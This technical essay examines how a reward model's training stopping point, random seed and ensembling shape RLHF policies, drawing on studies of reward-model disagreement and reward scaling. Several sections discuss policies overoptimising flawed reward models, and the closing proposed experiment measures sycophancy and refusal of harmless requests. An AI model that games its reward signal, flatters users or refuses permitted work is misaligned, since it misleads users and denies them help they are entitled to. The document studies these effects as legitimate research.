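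Reinforcement learning can be even less stable. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps because even nearby checkpoints can perform very differently. In the most extreme case, selecting the checkpoint by validation reward gave an average score of 52.5% on a mathematics contest, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points across three seeds. Keeping the last checkpoint gave an average of 47.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

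A flat validation curve makes the chosen step especially unpredictable. In the three-direction example, a modest validation set could not distinguish the checkpoints at t = 24 and t = 69, although the later one has learned more than twice as much of the accuracy weight. A developer who repeated the procedure with new validation pairs might get either model. The weight the model gives to accuracy would then depend on which pairs were sampled, rather than on a deliberate choice.

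### Reward models that differ only in seed

Eisenstein and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of disagreement between reward models. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task. On Reddit summarisation, the 25 largest models, with 3 billion weights each, ranked an average of 71.4% of validation pairs correctly, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

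The researchers then had the reward models choose the best of several new summaries. The table shows how often two of the largest models chose the same one.

| Number of summaries | Agreement by chance | Same pretrained model | Different pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 86% | 78% |
| 16 | 6% | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 2% | 43% | 26% |

The column for the same pretrained model shows what a developer could expect from repeating only the preference training. With 16 candidates, the second reward model would choose a different summary 43% of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data in each run, so these disagreements reflect any differences in stopping point as well as the direct effects of the seed.

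Many of the disagreements were between summaries of similar quality. When one model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. That gap was 89% as large when scored by models with the same pretraining, and 76% as large when scored by models with different pretraining. A second run would therefore usually score the first run's choice well above average, even when it scored another summary higher.

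Larger models did not agree more. With 16 summaries, agreement between models that shared pretraining fell from 70% at 220 million weights to 57% at 3 billion, although accuracy rose from 65.8% to 71.4%. The pattern was similar for responses from a helpful assistant. These models are small and date from 2023, so the exact rates may not apply to current reward models, but the results give no reason to expect that scale alone would remove the disagreement.

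Broad tendencies seem easier to reproduce than individual choices. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained policies on mixtures of political views, using three seeds. All three reproduced the general pattern that training on an unbalanced mixture amplified the imbalance. The DPO runs in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* also learned preference pairs in a consistent order. Two reward models could therefore share a bias towards easily learned preferences but disagree about many individual responses.

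### What averaging several models can fix

Developers can reduce the effect of the seed by training an *ensemble*, a group of reward models whose scores they combine. The simplest method is to take the mean. More cautious methods are to take the lowest score, or to subtract from the mean a penalty that grows with the spread of the scores.

In the linear case, averaging many models removes the effects of random starting weights. Like weight averaging, it still leaves slowly learned preferences mostly unlearned, so the ensemble's results would be more repeatable but have the same bias.

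Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. They used their largest reward models to choose among 64 summaries, and a still larger reward model compared each choice with an ordinary output. A single reward model's choices won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an average of five models with the same pretraining and 90.0% for five with different pretraining. But when all the models in an ensemble shared an error, averaging did not correct it. Policies trained to be helpful began to write lists in about half of their responses, compared with about 8% in the preference data.

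*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reported more favourable results, with cautious ensembles practically eliminating overoptimization under best-of-N sampling. Its preference labels came from a larger reward model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgments for summaries and assistant responses. Synthetic labels may contain fewer patterns that mislead every ensemble member in the same way.

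### What a report needs to state

A recorded seed can help a developer repeat a run on the same hardware and software, but it doesn't show whether another seed would have led to the same decision. For others to repeat the stopping decision and judge how stable it is, a report needs to include:

- the starting model, number of distinct pairs, batch size and optimizer, and how batches group pairs from the same prompt;
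- the peak learning rate, warm-up and schedule, including the planned length of the run;
- the full stopping criterion, including what it measures, how often, with what threshold or patience, and how it breaks ties;
- the size of the validation set, and whether the developers held out random pairs, whole prompts or whole people;
- the chosen step and the complete validation curve, so that readers can see whether other steps were nearly as good;
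- the chosen step, accuracy and rankings for several seeds.

Banerjee and colleagues stopped training their first reward model when its loss reached 0.3, but they don't say whether they measured the loss on a single batch or as a running average. With batches of 32 pairs, one batch could reach 0.3 by chance long before the average did, so a second run that used the wrong measure could stop at a different point and give a different reward model.

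Chang and colleagues recommend choosing the checkpoint before testing it on independent data, and reporting how it compares with the final checkpoint. Reporting results for all seeds is also more informative than reporting only the best. Malik and colleagues' main comparison gives the top model across seeds and hyperparameters. This is reasonable for finding a strong reward model but overstates what a typical run would achieve. If scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best of three seeds would score about 0.6 points above average.

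To compare rankings, developers can have the models from different seeds score the same sets of new responses, then report how often the models give the same response the highest score. This requires no new human labels and takes little compute once the models are trained.

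## What the stopping point does to the policy

Users see a policy's responses, not the reward model scores that developers used to train or select it, so a different stopping point matters to users only if it changes those responses. Longer training can change them in two ways. It usually widens the margins between scores, which gives the scores more influence over the policy. It also changes how much each preference counts in the scores, which affects what kind of response the policy learns to produce.

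### Larger scores act like a weaker penalty

Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy weights each response by e^(r/β), so tripling every score has the same effect as dividing β by three. With β at 1, a 1-point gap between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by 2.7. Tripling the scores raises that factor to 20.

Tripling the scores therefore produces a policy that the developer could already reach by adjusting β. The risk is that they change the stopping point and leave β alone. In the earlier example of a single pair, the margin grows from 2.18 at t = 10 to 4.57 at t = 100. With β at 0.5, the factor on the odds grows from 78 to about 9,300, and the developer would have to raise β to 1.05 to bring it back to 78. Someone who copies β from a project with a one-epoch reward model, then trains their own for three epochs, may unintentionally weaken the penalty.

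The scale of the reward scores does not affect best-of-N, and in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) expect it to have little effect on their reinforcement learning, because multiplying the whole loss by a constant barely changes Adam's steps. But they set the KL penalty to zero in most of their experiments. With a positive penalty, rescaling the scores changes the balance between reward and penalty, and Adam does not correct for that change.

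Normalising the scores for each prompt, as Wang and colleagues do, also cancels a uniform change of scale, but not a change in the preferences' relative weights. Suppose a policy writes four responses to one prompt, one for each combination of long or short and accurate or inaccurate. The long ones are 1 unit longer, and the accurate ones are 0.3 units more accurate. As before, the full fit puts a weight of 0.5 on length and 4 on accuracy.

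| Reward model | Score gap from length | Score gap from accuracy | Length gap after normalising | Accuracy gap after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at t = 10 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 1.95 | 0.45 |
| Stopped at t = 100 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 1.67 |
| Full fit | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

At t = 10, the policy earns more than four times as much reward for length as for accuracy, with or without normalisation, but by t = 100 it earns more for accuracy.

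Normalising rewards can strengthen a weakly learned preference when nothing else separates the responses. If all four responses had the same length, their rewards would differ only because of accuracy, and the gap between accurate and inaccurate responses would become 2 at any checkpoint. But normalising also enlarges meaningless differences, such as those left over from a randomly initialised scoring layer.

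### Reward variance and the speed of policy training

The formula with e^(r/β) describes a policy after unlimited training. Developers usually stop much sooner, so the speed of improvement matters too. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, relate it to *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. When those scores are nearly equal, training has little to tell it which responses to make more likely. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

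(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c². If nothing else changed, tripling the scores would cut this minimum time by about half. Because the result is a lower bound, wide margins allow fast training but don't guarantee it. All of the paper's further results assume exact gradients, which can't be computed in practice for a language model, and some assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every response.

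Reward variance also depends on what the model has learned. In the example above, if the responses to a prompt differ only in accuracy, the variance is 0.0033 at t = 10 and 0.36 under the full fit. If every prompt were like this, the minimum time would be 4.8 times as long with the stopped model. Normalising scores within each prompt would close this gap, but dividing all of a model's scores by one constant would not if other kinds of response determined the constant.

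To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion weights against six reward models. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, in place of human judgment. Five of the models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own responses. The sixth ranked every pair as ArmoRM did but gave very similar scores to the responses the policy was likely to give. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale, so differences in variance reflected how far apart each model scored the policy's responses.

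Across six reward models, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in true reward after one epoch of policy training was 0.83. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. The perfectly accurate model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. Six models is a small sample, and they did not differ in stopping point. Still, the result shows that the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy may not be the one that improves a policy fastest.

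The best reward model also depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly. A developer who chose a checkpoint by training one policy on it could find that another checkpoint works better for the next policy. Best-of-N does not require this variance in scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however close together its scores are.

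### What stopping the policy can repair

Developers can also limit the damage from a flawed reward model by ending policy training early or raising the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues gave the standard account of how far this helps. They used a reward model with 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model, in place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. As they optimised policies against the smaller models, the gold score first rose and then usually fell. For best-of-N, it followed

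gold score = a√k − bk,

where k is the KL divergence from the original policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at k = (a/2b)². Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a logarithm in the second term.

Adding a KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner. But at any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping of the policy. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings. If it holds, the penalty and the policy's stopping point determine where the policy ends up on the curve of gold score against KL divergence, while the reward model's training determines the curve itself.

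In the earlier three-option example, option 1 has a true reward of 1, the other two have 0, and option 3 won its only comparison by luck. At t = 10, the reward model scores option 1 highest. By about t = 880, it scores option 3 above option 1 by 0.2, and option 1 above option 2 by 1. The table shows the ideal policy's average true reward when the starting policy chooses each option equally often.

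| β | Reward model stopped at t = 10 | Reward model stopped at t = 880 |
|---|---|---|
| No policy training | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

With the later checkpoint, weakening the penalty first raises the true reward and then lowers it, a small example of overoptimization. The best β, about 0.75, avoids this decline, but the true reward is still only 0.39. With the earlier checkpoint, the true reward approaches 1.

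Stopping the reward model early can also cause errors that changing the policy's penalty strength, β, cannot fix. In the version with a fourth option that won all five of its comparisons, the stopped model scored option 4 far below option 1, although the evidence favoured option 4. If the policy starts out choosing all options equally often, no value of β makes it choose option 4 more often than option 1. A stronger penalty only keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

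Stopping the policy early may favour the same easily learned qualities as stopping the reward model early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that, under DPO and similar methods, smaller models and models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. If policies trained with a separate reward model rely on simple features in the same way, stopping both runs early could exaggerate a preference for length twice.

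The right amount of policy training also depends on how much preference data the reward model had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model it as choosing among responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation D. If a developer has n comparisons and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt, they prove that

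gain in true reward ≤ D √(2 × min{k, log(1 + 2pn)}).

Once k reaches the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this ceiling. If pn grows from 10,000 to 100,000, the useful KL divergence grows from about 9.9 to 12.2, and the ceiling rises by only 11%. In experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights and labels from a 70-billion-weight model, the square-root-of-logarithm form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

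The ceiling applies to any reward model trained on those comparisons, so a good stopping point can bring the policy closer to it but can't raise it. The theory treats quality as a single number, so it doesn't cover which qualities improve.

### When a better reward model arrives too late

Developers often collect new comparisons on the trained policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, labeled by a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the trained reward models had 70 or 160 million. In the first round, the true score dropped sharply to below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200.

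Training on the comparisons from all rounds together gave the best results, and most methods improved little after the third round. The reward models always trained for five epochs, so a model with four rounds of data took about four times as many steps as a model with one. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the benefit of more comparisons from the effect of more training.

The starting point of each new policy also mattered, and restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, a policy that had overoptimised in an early round did not recover, even after they retrained the reward model on newer data. Starting from a mixture of earlier policies' weights improved the average result, but the most badly overoptimised runs still did not recover. So if a poorly chosen checkpoint damages a policy, the developer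 may need to discard that policy as well as correct the reward model.

### Policies trained on shorter and longer reward-model runs

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared reward models with very different amounts of training. They used separate reward models to score the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers to ambiguous questions.

| Quality | Training steps of the reward models | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the judge |
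|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

Chen and colleagues trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models trained for a moderate number of steps. They conclude that highly accurate reward models can lead to overfitting.

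Differences in reward variance could also explain the results for relevance and completeness, but not for factuality. For relevance, the reward model that produced the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one. For completeness, its rewards were lower on average but also more variable. For factuality, its rewards were less variable.

The judges are a serious weakness because they were themselves reward models and, as the table shows, barely more accurate than the best ones under test. A judge that is wrong about 30% of the time could miss a real improvement or reward a mistake it shares with the reward model under test. If most of the reward models had moderate accuracy, chance alone would also tend to place the winner among them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture. They also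 halted PPO whenever the policy moved too far from its starting point, so their results combine the effects of two stopping rules.

Malik and colleagues ran PPO on a larger policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models. Four pairs of these models appear to differ only in the number of epochs. Each PPO score below is the trained policy's average over nine tests, and each best-of-16 score is an average over seven.

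| Reward model's starting model, data and learning rate | Epochs | PPO score | Best-of-16 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B RL, Skywork and Tulu data, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1, then 2 | 59.9, then 59.8 | 51.7, then 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork data, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1, then 2 | 58.5, then 57.0 | 49.2, then 50.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2, then 3 | 60.1, then 59.6 | 52.2, then 51.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1, then 3 | 60.7, then 60.2 | 51.5, then 48.0 |

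The longer run led to a slightly worse PPO policy in all four pairs. But two reward models with identical listed settings produced policies scoring 59.5 and 60.3, so three of the four differences are within ordinary variation. If extra epochs made no difference, all four differences would have the same sign by chance one time in eight. The figures support Malik and colleagues' conclusion that training a reward model for several epochs does not inherently harm the policy.

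In the last pair, two extra epochs at a high learning rate lowered performance by 3.5 points under best-of-16 but by only half a point under PPO. The drop may be smaller under PPO because those figures come from the best policy checkpoint across several settings, which could hide damage that appears later in the run. A developer who used fixed settings might see a larger drop.

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu and colleagues trained reward models on standard labels and on smoothed ones. In each case they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and used it to train a policy with 125 million parameters using PPO. The true reward kept growing with the smoothed-label reward model but began to fall within a few thousand steps with the standard one, so stopping at the lowest validation loss was not enough to prevent overoptimization.

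Smoothing can also make margins smaller, which may slow the policy's training. The policy trained on smoothed labels might then have been at an earlier point on its own curve after the same number of steps. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would test this. Zhu and colleagues did so in a small simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options and only one random seed. When the KL penalty was weak, the smoothed model led to the best option, while the standard one overoptimised.

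### Shorter answers from later checkpoints

Best-of-N ignores the scale of the reward model's scores, so it separates the effect of scale on the policy from the effect of what the reward model has learned. If different checkpoints select different kinds of response, what the reward model has learned must have changed.

The clearest example comes from Wang and colleagues' best-of-256 tests of *WorldPM* checkpoints. On both AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, the responses the reward model chose became shorter on average as training continued. The 72-billion-parameter reward model also chose shorter responses than the 7-billion one. This is consistent with the models relying on length early in training.

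A system that returned the winning response would therefore give users longer answers with an early checkpoint than with a later one. The two benchmarks disagreed about which checkpoint was best, probably because their judges weighted length differently. When Wang and colleagues corrected the AlpacaEval scores for length, the larger reward model's advantage appeared there too.

So a reward model's changing preference for length can carry over to the policy, at least when developers use best-of-N. However, later *WorldPM* checkpoints had also been trained on more judgments, and the amount of data seemed to matter more for overall performance than training time did. The shorter answers may therefore come mostly from the additional data, and the stopping point could have a smaller effect when the dataset is fixed.

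### Do data and the base model matter far more?

Even if all of this is true, there is good evidence that the stopping point is a minor detail. In a control experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a reward model for four epochs instead of one and found no change in the gold score after optimisation. Training for one epoch on four times as much data did substantially better.

Wang and colleagues report similarly large effects from data. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets and used each model to choose among 64 responses. The Arena Hard score was 65.9 with about 7,000 pairs, 67.9 with 100,000 and 72.4 with 800,000, although the datasets differed in content as well as size. Starting from *WorldPM* instead of an ordinary language model added 4.4 points with the smallest dataset and 2.2 with the largest.

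The base model had an even clearer effect in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs. Three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of all 17, but the policies trained with them scored only 54.5 to 56.4, compared with 54.1 before PPO. Policies trained with reward models from their own Tulu lineage, with suitable training data, scored 59.5 to 60.7. The choice of base model therefore changed the PPO score by at least 3 points, while extra epochs changed it by at most 1.5.

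The objection is right if the goal is to improve average quality, and a developer with a limited budget should probably spend it on data and a suitable base model. But individual scores can change while the average stays about the same. On RewardBench 2, a second epoch changed one Qwen-based reward model's average by 0.3 points but lowered its safety score by about 10. A policy trained on the later checkpoint could also become less safe without any visible change in its own average. The PPO figures above are averages over nine tests, so they can't show whether this happens.

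The control experiment by Gao and colleagues has a similar limit. Their gold model always labelled the response it scored higher as the preferred one, so the data contained no careless mistakes that the reward model could memorise over extra epochs, and no disagreement between annotators. They also measured only the gold score, and two policies could reach the same score with different mixtures of length, caution and accuracy.

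The choice of data also affects the choice of stopping point, because better-chosen pairs can reduce what the reward model fails to learn when training stops early. But the developer still has to choose a checkpoint for any given dataset, and changing the checkpoint takes much less work than collecting new comparisons.

### An experiment that would isolate the stopping point

None of the experiments above shows how the reward model's stopping point alone affects how long, flattering or cautious a trained policy's responses are. They either measured other qualities or, like *WorldPM*, changed the amount of data along with the stopping point.

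A suitable experiment would start from one language model and one fixed set of human comparisons, with several annotators labeling some of the pairs. After a warm-up, the learning rate would stay constant so that a checkpoint would not depend on the planned length of the run. The developer would save reward models after, for example, a quarter, a half, one, two and four epochs, and repeat the run with five seeds. Up to one epoch, each later checkpoint would have been trained on more pairs. The checkpoints at one, two and four epochs would all have been trained on the same pairs, so comparing them would isolate the effect of repeated training.

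The developer could test best-of-N first, which would need little compute because all 25 reward models could score the same stored responses. For reinforcement learning, the developer would rescale each checkpoint's scores on the same held-out pairs, train policies with several values of β, and compare the policies at equal KL divergence. Three values of β would require 75 policies. This comparison would show whether the checkpoints still led to different policies with the effect of scale removed.

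The tests would measure average response length, how often the policy refuses harmless requests, and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They would also record how often different groups of annotators prefer each policy's responses. With 1,000 harmless requests per policy, a rise in refusals from 5% to 8% would be about 2.7 times its standard error, large enough to detect. Average benchmark scores would help check whether any such change was just a general loss of quality.

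To show an effect of the stopping point, differences between checkpoints would need to exceed those between seeds. If policies trained with the one-epoch and four-epoch reward models differed no more than policies from two one-epoch runs, repeating the data would have no detectable effect on the policy's behaviour in that setting. If the one-epoch and four-epoch policies differed consistently in refusals or length but had similar average scores, developers who chose between the checkpoints by average score would change the policy's behaviour without noticing.
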